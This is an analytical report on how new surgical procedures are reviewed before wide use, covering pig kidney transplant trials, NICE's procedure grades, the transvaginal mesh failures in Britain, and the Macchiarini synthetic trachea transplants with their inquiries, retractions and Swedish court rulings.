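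Tim Andrews, 66, had the operation at the same hospital on 25 January 2025. Daily Tribune's *Pig Kidney Bridge to Human Transplant Marks Medical First* (2026) summarizes the study his doctors published in *The Lancet* that September. Doctors successfully treated an early episode of rejection, and he went 271 days without dialysis. After about six months, they reduced his immune-suppressing drugs because he had an infection. Small blood vessels in the kidney later became damaged and inflamed, and the kidney failed. He went back on dialysis until January 2026, when he received a human kidney from a deceased donor. His doctors found no evidence that the pig kidney had made his body more likely to reject the human one, and detected no infection from the pig.

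By September 2026, eGenesis had supplied pig kidneys for five patients under expanded access. Three had gone more than eight months without dialysis, and two had since received human kidneys. One of the five, Molly Falco, received her pig kidney on 22 November 2025 and still had it a year later, the longest anyone is known to have lived with one. She needed no hospital stay after February, though she tires easily and her medicines cause a slight tremor, according to HealthDay's *I'm Amazed Every Day* (2026). Her doctor, Leonardo Riella, said it was too early to declare success.

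The first formal trial had begun by then. In 2025 surgeons at NYU Langone Health in New York performed the first transplant in EXPAND, United Therapeutics' trial of kidneys from pigs with ten gene edits. The first group consists of six patients at two hospitals. The investigators had to wait 12 weeks after the first transplant before doing the second. Once all six patients have reached 12 weeks, an independent committee reviews the results and decides whether the trial should continue. The company also reviews the results with the FDA. The main follow-up lasts 24 weeks, but the investigators will monitor recipients for the rest of their lives, partly to check for infections from the pig.

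United Therapeutics has since started a second kidney trial, EXTEND, for people who can't have a human kidney transplant or are more likely to die or remain without one than to receive one within five years. The FDA has also cleared the company's heart trial, EXPRESS, for up to two patients at first. The company must give the FDA at least 12 weeks of data on the first patient before the second has a transplant. The eGenesis trial, RESTORE, is due to start in January 2027 at ten hospitals, with 33 patients aged 50 to 70 who are waiting for a human kidney.

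The companies' announcements give the FDA's conditions but not its reasons. The agency's general rules allow expanded access only for patients with a serious disease and no comparable alternative, when the possible benefit justifies the risk and the treatment won't interfere with trials. Andrews's doctors could make a strong case under those rules because they estimated that he had a 9 percent chance of getting a human kidney within five years, and a more than 40 percent risk of dying or coming off the waiting list.

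The 12-week pauses make sense as protection against early harm, since both the rejection episode and the death of the first kidney patient happened within 12 weeks. But the blood-vessel damage that made Andrews's kidney fail appeared only after about six months. The transplant might well have counted as a success in a trial that measured outcomes at 24 weeks, which is a good reason to follow patients for much longer.

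### Was this an early stage?

Formal study of pig kidney transplants began very early in terms of patient numbers. The National Kidney Foundation's *A Second Chance at Life* (2026) says that only a handful of people had received a pig kidney before the trials started, far fewer than had received high-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer before its trial results were published. The trials were slower to start in terms of time, at least for eGenesis, whose trial will begin nearly three years after its first patient's transplant, but no hospital could adopt the operation as routine care in the meantime.

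The trials also started before the technique was stable, since the companies use different pigs and doctors are still working out which drugs to give. They therefore meet the commissioners' call for formal study at an "early stage", except perhaps on the strictest reading, that such study should begin with the first patient.

Even on that reading, the expanded-access patients may qualify. Their doctors were trying to help them but also monitored rejection, antibodies and pig infections to learn about the procedure, and published the results. Under the Belmont Report, this combination of research and practice should go to an IRB. In IDEAL's terms, the work on dead bodies was preclinical, the expanded-access patients belong to the idea stage, and the first six EXPAND patients belong roughly to the development stage.

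Surgeons' restraint doesn't fully explain this good record. A gene-edited kidney is a product that needs the FDA's permission, so no surgeon could legally transplant one on her own initiative. A surgeon who invents a new way of joining two blood vessels doesn't need that permission.

Starting early also doesn't guarantee a useful answer. EXPAND's listed measures of effectiveness are the recipients' survival, kidney function and quality of life, none of which compares them with similar patients who stay on dialysis. The early research on high-dose chemotherapy had the same weakness. The trials are also small. Even if all 33 patients in RESTORE survived, that result would be compatible with a true death rate of nearly 9 percent.

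### When there are too few patients

Muskens and colleagues raise the most practical objection to staged study, that some conditions are too rare for it. Few people have tumours at the base of the skull, not all of them could have the operation through the nose, and the difference between the old and new operations may be small. Suppose a new operation cuts the complication rate from 10 percent to 5. A trial would need about 430 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. If ten hospitals each saw ten suitable patients a year and enrolled all of them, recruitment would take almost nine years. By then surgeons might have moved on to a different technique. The problem is worse for gene therapies designed for a single patient.

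This is a good argument against requiring a large trial for every procedure, but not against formal study. Muskens and colleagues themselves think that protocols and registries are feasible in neurosurgery, and that surgeons should always be able to get consent and ethics approval when they evaluate a new procedure. Hirst and colleagues recommend registries that start with the first patient and collect only the data needed to reliably identify the patient, the procedure and the main influences on the result. Surgeons at different hospitals can then pool their few cases, and researchers may later run a randomized trial within the registry at lower cost. *No frugal innovation without frugal evaluation* applies the IDEAL stages to places with little money for research.

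A registry with a stated question and fixed rules about what to record would meet the commissioners' description of a protocol. Provided surgeons enter their failures, it can show sooner than scattered case reports whether an operation is dangerous. Hirst and colleagues suggest making registration a professional or legal duty, or a condition of publishing a first-in-human case. A registry is much less reliable for showing that an operation works better than the alternative, because surgeons still choose which patients get it.

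The lightest form of formal study is a protocol for one patient. Before operating, the surgeon writes down why she has chosen this patient, what she will do and measure, and what would make her stop. One patient can be informative if the outcome would be very unlikely without the treatment. Andrews had kidney failure, so 271 days without dialysis is strong evidence that the pig kidney was working. His case can't show whether people with pig kidneys live longer than they would have on dialysis. Answering that will take many more patients and a comparison group.

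## Who reviews a new procedure before it is widely used?

The Belmont Report left it to medical practice committees to insist on formal research, but Congress never required hospitals to create a committee for that purpose. The closest equivalent in an American hospital is the committee that decides which operations each surgeon may perform. It mainly considers the surgeon's training and record, so a well-qualified surgeon may get permission for an operation that nobody has studied. Britain has a national programme as well as hospital committees. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for the National Health Service (NHS) in England, has assessed new procedures for more than twenty years.

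### How a procedure reaches NICE

In 1996, British doctors' specialist colleges set up a voluntary register of new procedures. A public inquiry later examined the deaths of children after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. Its chairman, Ian Kennedy, recommended in 2001 that a surgeon should have to satisfy a research ethics committee before performing an untried invasive procedure for the first time. NICE took over the register's work soon afterwards, and the Department of Health set out the new programme's remit in a 2003 circular. A minister told Parliament the next year that the programme's purpose was to determine whether procedures were safe enough and worked well enough for the NHS (Hansard, 2004). That doesn't depend on what the surgeon intends, so NICE can assess a procedure without deciding whether it is research or practice.

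Anyone can start the process by notifying NICE of a procedure, but most notifications come from clinicians. The regulator that monitors serious incidents with medical devices can also notify NICE if it receives worrying reports. NICE's *Notifications about interventional procedures* covers novel procedures whose safety or efficacy is uncertain, and variations on established procedures that may differ from the originals in safety or efficacy. A slightly longer incision doesn't qualify, and neither does a surgeon's first attempt at a well-established operation. These criteria are close to the test based on uncertain risk that Birchley and colleagues proposed, and narrower than the policies of most NHS hospitals, which also cover a clinician's first use of a procedure.

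Under NICE's *Remit of the programme*, the procedure must also involve a cut, a puncture, entry into a body cavity, or the use of radiation, electromagnetic energy or sound. It must already be available to patients or be about to come into use outside formal research. If nobody in Britain is using it yet, or there is no evidence to assess, NICE puts it on a list and waits. A surgeon's first patients will therefore usually have had the operation before NICE can advise on it.

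Patients' protection depends on the hospital. NICE tells clinicians that they must always get approval for a new procedure through their hospital's governance system, and that the medical director should notify NICE of the procedure if the clinician hasn't. A 2003 circular made an exception for emergencies. A doctor with no other way to treat a patient at serious risk could go ahead without approval, but had to inform the hospital's governance committee within 72 hours.

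Once NICE accepts a procedure, its staff spend about ten weeks defining what they will assess. They or an outside academic group then review the published evidence, which takes another 12 to 30 weeks, according to NICE's *Processes for developing guidance in the HealthTech programme*. An advisory committee discusses the review with experts and patients, then agrees on draft recommendations in private. Interested organizations have 15 working days to comment on the draft. After NICE's executives approve the final version, these organizations have 21 days to point out factual errors or breaches of the process.

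Even at its fastest, the process takes more than six months. Surgeons may keep using the procedure in the meantime, but NICE expects them and their hospitals to make extra arrangements for consent, governance, audit and research.

### Four grades of recommendation

NICE's *Draft recommendations* describes the four grades the committee can give, which NICE recently renamed. *Decision-making by the NICE Interventional Procedures Advisory Committee* (Carroll, Dickson and colleagues, 2019) counted 496 recommendations published between 2003 and 2018. The table combines both sources.

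| Grade, with its earlier name | State of the evidence | What surgeon and hospital should do | Number, 2003–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can be used (standard arrangements) | Adequate in quality, quantity and consistency | Follow the usual rules on consent, audit and governance | 248 (50%) |
| Can be used with evidence generation (special arrangements) | Significant uncertainty about safety or efficacy, or too little evidence | Tell the patient about the uncertainty and collect data through audit or research | 185 (37%) |
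| More research is needed (research only) | Substantial uncertainty, or the procedure is still experimental | Perform it only in formal research that an ethics committee has approved | 55 (11%) |
| Should not be used (do not use) | No efficacy, or unacceptable risks | Stop performing it | 8 (2%) |

The closest official equivalent of the Belmont Report's sentence on radically new procedures is NICE's "more research is needed", which it used sparingly. In 240 cases, NICE's committee allowed some use of a procedure but thought the evidence too uncertain for routine care. In 77 percent of those cases, surgeons could keep operating outside a study. They were supposed to collect data, but an audit was enough, and audits usually have no comparison group.

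The committee judges each procedure individually rather than by a formula. Carroll and colleagues found that, excluding a few extreme values, the published evidence covered an average of 4,867 patients for procedures given standard arrangements, 709 for special arrangements and 386 for research only. But the committee recommended standard arrangements for one procedure based on 226 patients, because the people it was meant for had few or no alternatives. In the same guidance, it recommended special arrangements for patients who could have a different operation. Treating the two groups differently is a sensible response to the worry that formal study will keep a new treatment from someone who has nothing else to try. The committee limited another procedure to research despite a large body of evidence, because the risks were clear, the benefits uncertain and the follow-up too short.

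Carroll and colleagues also found that recommendations for standard arrangements became rarer over the period, and that by the end research-only recommendations outnumbered them. They think the committee has come to expect more evidence. They may be right, but their counting method could exaggerate the trend. NICE reviews its less favourable recommendations every three years and replaces them with newly dated guidance, while favourable recommendations keep their original date. If the count left out the replaced guidance, the committee would look more lenient in the early years than it was.

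None of NICE's grades is legally binding, but MTRC's *Med Tech-related technology assessments from NICE in April 2026* (2026), a consultancy's summary, reports that hospitals and the bodies that pay them typically follow NICE. Some of the recommendations carry more force because funding depends on them. Mid and South Essex ICB, which buys NHS care for part of eastern England, won't fund a procedure outside research if NICE has limited it to research. NICE doesn't license surgeons or inspect operating theatres, so it depends on others to find out whether a surgeon told her patients about the uncertainty.

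### The programme since 2024

In December 2024 NICE's staff asked its board to merge the procedures programme with the programmes for medical devices and diagnostic tests. NICE's *HealthTech Manual* (2024) set out the plan, which was meant to replace several processes with one. The new arrangements apply to procedures whose assessment started after 14 July 2025, according to NICE's *Interventional procedures programme manual*. In November 2025 that manual stopped listing Scotland among the nations where the guidance applies. In January 2026 NICE moved existing guidance into a new numbered series without changing the recommendations. NICE's *Update information* shows this for one early example.

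The advisory committee continued after the merger. According to NICE's *Interventional Procedures Advisory Committee (IPAC) meeting minutes* (2026), it met on 7 May to discuss two procedures. In one, surgeons restore warm blood flow to a donor's abdomen after death to preserve the liver for transplant. In the other, doctors block an artery to treat bleeding on the surface of the brain. NICE also still uses the four grades. In April it allowed doctors to treat a rare type of spinal fluid leak by blocking a vein, provided they generate more evidence.

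The larger change concerns cost. The procedures committee used to be the only one at NICE that ignored it. NICE's *Eligibility criteria for using the prioritisation framework*, a draft that went out for consultation in April 2026, would allow cost to be a reason to assess a procedure, alongside safety and efficacy. NICE expected to publish the final version in July. The NHS has good reason to care about cost, but economic modelling takes time, and the merged programme has a longer timetable for topics that need a lot of it. During that time, more patients could have a procedure before NICE issues any advice. The draft would remove one delay, because NICE would send the procedures it selects straight to assessment without making them compete with other topics for priority.

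NICE may already have a queue of proposals to consider. In June 2026, its *Topic prioritisation* list had 47 topics awaiting a decision, and most of the recent ones were procedures. Several topics had dates from the summer of 2025. If those dates show when NICE received the proposals, some had waited nearly a year for it to decide whether to assess them.

### Committees inside the hospital

NICE usually assesses a new operation only after the first patients have had it, so somebody at the hospital has to review it before then. In Britain this is often a new-procedures or clinical-effectiveness committee. Moura (2025), in *Transparent oversight is key to safe surgical innovation*, summarizes an article from the Royal College of Surgeons' *Bulletin* on these committees. They check whether NICE has issued guidance on the procedure and whether the procedure needs ethics review, though practice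 varies between hospitals. The article recommends a structured risk assessment for any change in surgical practice, because most innovation consists of small changes that can still alter the risks. It also calls for a national database of procedures newly approved by hospitals. Without one, surgeons at one hospital may repeat a procedure that has already failed at another.

The table compares British new-procedures committees, the local innovations committees that the Society of University Surgeons proposed for American hospitals in 2008, and IRBs, whose membership and powers come from federal regulations.

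| | British new-procedures committee | The Society's innovations committee | IRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Usually the first use of a procedure at the hospital or by the clinician | A planned innovation that meets any of the Society's five conditions | Research on human subjects |
| Membership | Each hospital decides | Local, so it would vary | At least five people, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution |
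| Speed | Varies | Would vary | Often too slow for an urgent case |
| Power to stop | Can refuse permission to operate at that hospital | Whatever the hospital gives it | Can reject or halt research, but has no authority over treatment |

An IRB has the firmest legal powers, but only over research. If it rejects a surgeon's protocol, she may still be able to offer the same operation as treatment unless her hospital stops her. A hospital committee can stop her whether she calls the operation research or treatment, so it is better placed to carry out the Belmont Report's duty to see that radically new procedures are formally studied. But it is less independent than an IRB, because its members may be the surgeon's friends or rivals, and the hospital may want the prestige and income a new operation brings.

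*Oversight in Surgical Innovation* rates both innovation committees and IRBs as moderately costly and time-intensive, and it rates only review within the surgeon's own department as quick. At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, the head of the department approved innovations and the hospital tracked the outcomes. Many of the surgeons said the system was easy to use and encouraged them to innovate. Their responses are useful evidence that surgeons will put up with review, but they don't show whether the review protected any children.

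The same article proposes to match the reviewer to the ethical problem. A surgeon would discuss an operation with her department if the science was uncertain. She would go to a hospital ethics committee if there were problems with consent, a vulnerable patient or her own conflict of interest, and to a regional or national committee if the hospital itself had a conflict. This makes good use of each group's expertise but gives too little weight to danger. An operation with poorly understood risks would need only a conversation with colleagues if the patient was a competent adult and the surgeon had no conflict of interest. She and the patient would still make the final decision. The surgeon would also decide for herself which category her case falls into.

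In 2018, ten years after the Society's statement, *Oversight in Surgical Innovation* reported that no hospital had made ethics committees a routine part of surgical practice and no surgical society offered a committee to advise individual innovators. The proposal seems to have had little effect, although British hospitals have set up their own version.

Lack of agreement may be one reason. *Surgical Innovation: The Ethical Agenda* (Broekman, Carrière and Bredenoord, 2016) reviewed 59 papers on the ethics of new operations. Most supported some kind of oversight, but their proposals ranged from new hospital committees to national registries, and they disagreed about where innovation ends and research begins. The review included only papers that argued for a position, so the agreement it found is among people who write about surgical ethics. Surgeons who see no need for oversight probably write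 fewer papers about it.

### A register in Australia

In 1998 the Royal Australasian College of Surgeons used government funding to set up the Australian Safety and Efficacy Register of New Interventional Procedures – Surgical (ASERNIP-S) to assess new surgical procedures. Although it is called a register, it has mostly done systematic reviews of published evidence. It can advise surgeons but can't forbid an operation, and surgeons have no general legal duty to report new ones to it.

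ASERNIP-S has also run audits, which come closer to a register. When surgeons began repairing swollen abdominal aortas from inside the vessel with a stent, it collected data on 961 patients who had the procedure between 1999 and 2001 and followed their results. A separate government committee, which advises on whether the public insurance scheme should pay for new medical services, had wanted better evidence. This division of labour has some advantages over NICE's approach. Surgeons may be more willing to share their results with their own college, while the government can use payment to influence what they do. But neither body has to approve an operation before the first patient has it, and the payment committee may never learn of a modified operation that a surgeon bills under an existing code.

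### Transvaginal mesh

The history of transvaginal mesh is a good test of the British system. Surgeons used this plastic netting for two conditions. They placed a narrow tape under the urethra to treat stress incontinence, in which a woman leaks urine when she coughs or exercises. They used larger sheets to support the vaginal wall in prolapse, in which the pelvic organs drop into the vagina. Both uses could cause serious complications, including chronic pain and mesh cutting through into the vagina, and the mesh was often very hard to remove.

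The tape came to Britain in the late 1990s. NICE assessed it in 2003 through its technologies programme and accepted it as one of several surgical options when other treatment had failed. Prolapse mesh went through NICE's procedures programme, whose committee recommended special arrangements in June 2008. The committee thought mesh might work better than ordinary repair, but there was little long-term evidence and complications could be severe. In December 2017 it limited the procedure to research because of serious safety concerns and inadequate evidence of long-term benefit.

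NHS Digital, the health service's statistics body, reported in 2018 that about 100,000 women in England had tape inserted for incontinence between April 2008 and March 2017, and about 27,000 had mesh inserted for prolapse, through either the abdomen or the vagina. The number of women given mesh for prolapse each year fell only from about 3,100 to about 2,700, so the 2008 recommendation doesn't seem to have held surgeons back much.

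It also didn't prevent a good trial. In 2017, Glazener and colleagues published the results of PROSPECT, a British randomized trial, in *The Lancet*. The trial compared ordinary prolapse repair with repair reinforced by synthetic mesh in 865 women. The mesh gave no benefit in the first two years, and more than one in ten women had a complication from it. Researchers could have learned this by studying a small fraction of the women who had mesh for prolapse in England while the special arrangements were in force.

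In July 2018 the government paused the use of mesh tape for incontinence, on the advice of a review led by Julia Cumberlege, a member of the House of Lords. Her final report, *First Do No Harm*, followed in July 2020. Many women told the review that nobody had properly explained the risks, and some had not known that their surgeon would use mesh. Doctors had often dismissed their pain. The review found that the health service didn't know how many women had received mesh or how many it had harmed, and recommended a central database of patients with implanted devices.

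Special arrangements were supposed to prevent these failures by requiring surgeons to explain the uncertainty and record the results. For prolapse mesh, then, practice fell short of the guidance. But most of the women had tape for incontinence, which NICE had accepted as an ordinary option, so their surgeons had only the usual duties of consent and audit. The guidance did not require anyone to follow these women for long enough to measure the lasting harm.

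### Missing powers and missed notifications

NICE knew about the prolapse mesh procedure, had identified its main dangers and had told surgeons what to do, so a lack of notifications can't explain what happened after 2008. The problem was that NICE could ask for data on every patient but couldn't make surgeons supply them, and no other body made sure that they did.

The committee's choice of grade also mattered. In 2008 it could have limited prolapse mesh to research. That advice would probably have had more effect, because a hospital can check whether a study exists more easily than it can check what a surgeon told each patient. The case for this limit was less clear then than it is now, because early results were promising and ordinary repair often fails. Still, nine years is a long time to leave a procedure in a category meant for significant uncertainty.

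The 2018 pause shows that the health service could restrict an operation when its leaders wanted to. They acted after years of campaigning by injured women. Routine data on complications might have warned them much sooner. American regulators had more formal power but were no quicker. The FDA had let manufacturers sell prolapse mesh because it was similar to older products, and did not order the last of them to stop selling it for transvaginal repair until April 2019. More power would not have helped either country much without reliable results to act on.

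Missed notifications are a bigger problem for new techniques that need no new device. The breast surgeon who devised the "cleavage-sparing mastectomy" did not submit it for review, so even a committee with every power in the table could have missed it. Hospitals could rely less on surgeons to report new techniques by letting theatre staff and anaesthetists notify the committee directly and protecting them if they do. The national database proposed in the *Bulletin* article would also help, but only with procedures that somebody has already reported to a hospital.

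Withholding payment is probably the most practical remedy for the lack of enforcement. An NHS body that refuses to fund research-only procedures outside a study could also refuse to fund a procedure under special arrangements unless the surgeon has entered the patient in a register. This would have worked well for mesh, which hospitals had to buy and could count, but it would miss a new technique recorded under an old name.

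## How did the synthetic trachea transplants escape review?

In June 2011 the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini replaced a patient's trachea, or windpipe, with a synthetic one at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm. It was the first such operation on a human. He did it openly, discussing the operation with colleagues beforehand and publishing an account in *The Lancet* that November. But no research ethics board reviewed it or any of the three further transplants he performed at the hospital over the next two years. He performed the four transplants on three patients, all of whom died.

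Two outside inquiries reported in 2016. Kjell Asplund, a professor of medicine who chaired Sweden's council on medical ethics, led the one for the hospital, which Region Stockholm's *The Macchiarini case* (2016) summarizes. In the other, *Karolinska Institutet and the Macchiarini case*, Heckscher, Carlberg and Gahmberg (2016) examined the Karolinska Institute, the medical university that employed Macchiarini jointly with the hospital.

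### What the implant was

Macchiarini had previously worked with tracheas from dead donors, which his team stripped of the donor's cells and covered with cells from the patient. In 2008 he and his colleagues reported a success with this method in Barcelona. According to the Swedish Prosecution Authority, donated tracheas had a problem with strength, and the team also wanted an implant that it could make quickly, fit to each patient and use without waiting for a donor. The team prepared the synthetic tube with stem cells from the patient's bone marrow and added growth-stimulating drugs, hoping that living tissue would grow on it. The prosecutors found that nobody involved was entirely clear how the implant would develop in the body.

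Researchers had tested parts of this idea in animals. Macchiarini's team had partly succeeded in transplanting tracheas from one pig to another. Other teams had grown the lining of the trachea on tubes made of a different synthetic material, and the animals' survival varied widely. But Region Stockholm's inquiry established that nobody had results from live animals for the combination Macchiarini used in patients. Asplund concluded that in 2011 it was too early even for a research study in humans.

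The Barcelona result was also weaker support than it seemed at the time. In 2023 Sweden's National Board for Investigation of Misconduct in Research found misconduct in a paper on that patient's first five years after the transplant. *The Lancet* then retracted two papers about it, according to the timeline in Karolinska Institutet's *The Macchiarini case*.

### The three patients in Stockholm

The first patient was a 36-year-old man whom doctors in Iceland had treated for a rare cancer of the trachea. They suspected a relapse, and an assessment from the United States proposed palliative care. Macchiarini operated at a clinic that had no heart-lung machine, which put the man's life at risk. The patient went home after about four weeks and finished his doctorate in 2012. By then he was repeatedly returning to the hospital with infections and other complications. He died in January 2014. The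 autopsy showed that the implant had come loose and no cancer remained.

The second patient, a 30-year-old American with tracheal cancer, had heard about the first transplant and contacted the hospital through his doctor. Macchiarini operated in November 2011 but did not remove all the cancer. Experts who advised the prosecutors thought it was already too advanced to cure, and that the surgeons should have stopped operating when they saw this. The patient died in March 2012. Nobody seems to have performed an autopsy.

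The third was a 22-year-old woman. Surgeons in Turkey had injured her trachea during an operation for sweaty hands. In July 2012 Macchiarini removed her right lung, and in August he gave her a synthetic trachea. It began to collapse, and he replaced it with another in July 2013. She suffered kidney failure and lost her oesophagus. The legal scholar Wahlberg (2023), in *Kirurg döms för misshandel efter att ha genomfört transplantationer av syntetiska luftstrupar*, reports that she had about 200 surgical procedures and spent more than three years in intensive care. She died in March 2017, ten months after American surgeons gave her a trachea and other organs from a donor.

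When Macchiarini gave the third patient her first implant, one of his two earlier patients was dead and the other had serious complications. Region Stockholm's inquiry found that the team had not gathered enough information about the first patient before operating on the other two. The team used three materials in the four transplants, partly because some were hard to sew or too stiff. Asplund took the changes as a sign that the team knew too little about its materials to put them in patients at all. All three patients developed large blood clots, and he could not rule out that the growth-stimulating drugs had contributed. The team had no permit to use those drugs for this purpose or at these doses.

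Asplund could find a signed consent form only for the first patient. He judged that the form did not enable the man to understand the procedure or to refuse it, and that an ethics board would have rejected the form. None of the three patients had a chance to discuss the decision with an independent expert. Norstedts Juridik's *Samtyckte inte till Macchiarinioperation* reports that a court later awarded damages to another man, who had not consented to the operation Macchiarini performed on him in May 2011.

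Macchiarini also operated abroad. By September 2016, seven of the nine people known to have received a synthetic trachea had died, according to the BBC's *Paolo Macchiarini*. Surgeons had replaced the implants of the other two, evidently including the woman from Turkey.

### What the papers claimed

The *Lancet* paper of November 2011 presented the first transplant as a "proof-of-concept study". That month, the patient's doctors referred him back to Stockholm with worsening symptoms. The institute later asked Bengt Gerdin, a retired professor at Uppsala University, to compare Macchiarini's papers with the evidence. He found that the *Lancet* paper described the patient's condition after five months, although nobody had examined him then. It also claimed an ethical permit that did not exist, according to Retraction Watch's *Macchiarini co-author objects to misconduct verdict in investigation*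 (2015).

Region Stockholm's inquiry raised the possibility that overly positive accounts of the first patient led colleagues not to question the later transplants. The paper on that patient can hardly have influenced the decision to operate on the second, which the team made at about the time of publication, but it could well have influenced the decision to operate on the third, nine months later.

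### Presented as care, reported as research

The hospital argued that the transplants were medical care for severely ill people who had no other treatment left. It called this "compassionate use" and said the operations had a "vital indication", meaning they were attempts to save a life. If they were care, nobody had to apply to an ethics board. But Heckscher and colleagues found that the Karolinska Institute cited the same operations as research successes when it evaluated how it had used its research funds.

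This resembles the relabelling that Jay Katz warned the US Senate about in 1973, but treatment was not merely a pretext. The prosecutors who examined the case in 2017 accepted that the main reason for operating was to help very sick people. The surgeon could have wanted both to cure his patients and to prove that his method worked.

Asplund rejected the hospital's argument. Sweden's Ethical Review Act covers scientifically based development as well as research, and a humanitarian motive does not remove the need for review. He also found that no patient's life had been in immediate danger before the operations. An ethics board would very probably have refused permission on the evidence available in 2011.

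Several other people and bodies could have stopped the transplants:

| Who | What they could have done | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's leaders | Refused to recruit him in 2010 | The vice-chancellor pushed the appointment through, and damaging references never reached the recruitment committee |
| The hospital's managers | Refused to employ him | They asked for references very late, then gave in to pressure from the institute |
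| Specialists at case conferences | Advised against a transplant | They did not discuss the evidence or the likely risks, and important expertise was missing |
| Two heads of department | Stopped an operation at their clinics | One department employed him and another hosted most of his operations, so responsibility was unclear |
| An ethical review board | Refused permission | Nobody applied |
| The Medical Products Agency | Refused permits for the implant and the drugs | Staff handled contacts with the authorities informally, mostly by telephone, and nobody applied |
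| The hospital's patient-safety staff | Analysed what had gone wrong | Nobody filed the report that would have started an analysis |

Only two bodies in the table, the ethics board and the Medical Products Agency, were independent of both the hospital and the institute, and both had to wait for an application. For everyone else, reviewing the transplants meant questioning a famous new colleague whom the institute's leaders had championed. Asplund described a culture of silence in which staff avoided openly criticizing their superiors, and thought groupthink had kept colleagues from asking hard questions. The specialists' conferences probably made things worse by lending support to the transplants and blurring who was responsible for them.

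The hospital's head of thoracic surgery eventually stopped allowing Macchiarini to operate, once he fully understood the results. The ear, nose and throat department still wanted to extend Macchiarini's appointment, but the hospital's director and his staff intervened, and the hospital ended it in November 2013 despite pressure from the institute.

The institute kept him as a researcher. Before extending his contract that year, his department asked him to describe his own work and used his description in its proposal, without evaluating the work itself. It also approved his outside work in Krasnodar, Russia, where he was starting a clinical study of the transplants.

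### The doctors who reported him

In June 2014 a Belgian researcher accused Macchiarini of scientific misconduct. The institute's ethics committee replied that the complaint was about scientific theory rather than ethics, and the institute cleared him in April 2015.

Four doctors at the hospital made a more damaging complaint in August 2014. Research Professional News' *Karolinska surgeon found guilty of misconduct* (2015) names them as Matthias Corbascio, Thomas Fux, Karl-Henrik Grinnemo and Oscar Simonson. They had found discrepancies between the *Lancet* paper and the patients' medical records. Three of them had co-authored some of the papers they reported, so they exposed themselves to criticism as well.

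The initial focus was on whether the doctors had opened the medical records unlawfully. Region Stockholm's inquiry called this focus unfortunate and said it could look like a reprisal against employees who report wrongdoing. The privacy concern was legitimate, but the records were also the only way to check whether the published results were true.

Gerdin (2015) investigated the doctors' complaints at the institute's request. In his *Statement of opinion on assignment ref. 2-2184/2014*, delivered on 13 May, he found misconduct in all seven papers he examined. Macchiarini and his co-authors denied misconduct. One colleague, the stem cell researcher Ola Hermanson, complained of "serious flaws and formal errors" in the investigation.

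On 28 August the vice-chancellor, Anders Hamsten, cleared Macchiarini of misconduct but conceded that the work fell below the institute's standards. He relied on new information in Macchiarini's defence without asking Gerdin to comment on it. Heckscher and colleagues thought this was a mistake and the decision poorly justified. They also noted that the institute never sent any of the six misconduct cases against Macchiarini to the Central Ethical Review Board, although the rules on higher education directed it to. Gerdin reviewed the new material on his own initiative and told Hamsten in December that he stood by his conclusion. By then the institute had given Macchiarini another year's contract.

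In January 2016 Swedish Television broadcast *Experimenten*, a three-part documentary about the transplants and the patients. Hamsten resigned in February, and the institute dismissed Macchiarini in March. Gerdin had already reported to the institute most of what the programme revealed about the papers, so publicity rather than new evidence probably changed the outcome.

### Misconduct findings and retractions

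The institute reopened the doctors' complaint and sent the papers to the national experts it had previously bypassed. The Expert Group on Scientific Misconduct (2017) reviewed six papers that mainly concerned synthetic tracheas. According to The Scientist's *Swedish Ethics Review Board*, the group found that the papers gave misleading, "beautifying" accounts of the patients' condition, withheld information and falsely claimed ethical approval.

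In June 2018 the institute held seven researchers responsible for misconduct in these papers and asked the journals to retract all six. It called another 31 authors blameworthy, according to Science|Business' *Seven researchers responsible for scientific misconduct in Macchiarini case* (2018). The next month, *The Lancet* retracted its paper on the first patient, nearly seven years after publishing it. Retraction Watch (2017) had counted 249 citations of the paper, including 50 since the journal published an expression of concern.

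The animal work had problems too. A study of artificial oesophaguses in rats was withdrawn by its authors in March 2017, after the institute had found misconduct. A separate inquiry that year found serious failings and missing records in Macchiarini's animal experiments, which the institute's new vice-chancellor called "ethically indefensible" (Karolinska Institutet, 2017). Another paper, on rat cells grown on synthetic materials, was not retracted until January 2024.

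### Why the first prosecution failed

In 2015 the Medical Products Agency and the Health and Social Care Inspectorate reported the missing permits to the police. Prosecutors closed both cases that August because the time limit for bringing charges had passed, so the offences most directly related to the lack of review never came to trial.

Another investigation examined whether Macchiarini had caused death or bodily harm by gross negligence. In October 2017 the Swedish Prosecution Authority concluded that he had been negligent and had deliberately taken serious risks. But it also had to prove that the patients would very probably have avoided death or injury with proper treatment, and it could not do so for any of them. The first patient might have died anyway, the second had no established cause of death, and the alternatives for the third were risky or unavailable.

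The patients' poor prospects protected the surgeon, first because the hospital cited them as a reason not to seek review, and later because they made it almost impossible to prove that the unreviewed operations had made matters worse. A controlled study of three patients would have had the same difficulty, but the team would at least have stated in advance what it expected to happen without the implant.

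### What the courts decided

Prosecutors reopened the case in December 2018. In September 2020 they charged Macchiarini with aggravated assault in all three cases, but no longer accused him of causing deaths. Swedish health care must be consistent with "science and proven experience", and Solna District Court ruled in June 2022 that the transplants were not. It also held that patients' consent could not excuse such complicated operations.

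The remaining defence was necessity, which permits an otherwise criminal act in the face of danger unless the act is indefensible. The District Court thought all three patients had been in danger. It accepted the first transplant because success was theoretically possible, and the second because the first seemed to be going well. By the third, one patient had died and another was seriously ill. The Local's *Swedish court finds Italian star surgeon guilty of 'causing bodily harm'* (2022) quotes the court as saying that the expected benefits were by then "quite simply not proportional to the risks". The court convicted Macchiarini of negligently causing bodily harm in that case and gave him a suspended sentence.

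Fins's complaint about caution seems to apply to the first patient, for whom an outside assessment had proposed only palliative care. Wahlberg replies, in effect, that a dying patient still has something to lose. An untested transplant can replace months of palliative care with months of complications. She thinks the District Court accepted the operation merely because it was not bound to fail, whereas necessity requires the expected benefit to outweigh the risk. Her objection seems right, since almost any treatment could succeed in theory.

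On 21 June 2023 the Svea Court of Appeal (2023) convicted Macchiarini of three counts of gross assault and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. It held that the first two patients had not been in an emergency because they were not close enough to death, and that the transplants would have been indefensible even if they had been. According to the judgment, quoted in Newsday's *Swedish appeals court ups surgeon's sentence for harm during experimental windpipe transplants*, they "could have lived for a not insignificant amount of time without the interventions". The third patient was in an emergency, but only after complications from the operation in which Macchiarini removed her lung. The court still thought the risks of a transplant were too great for such an uncertain benefit, even if she had no alternative.

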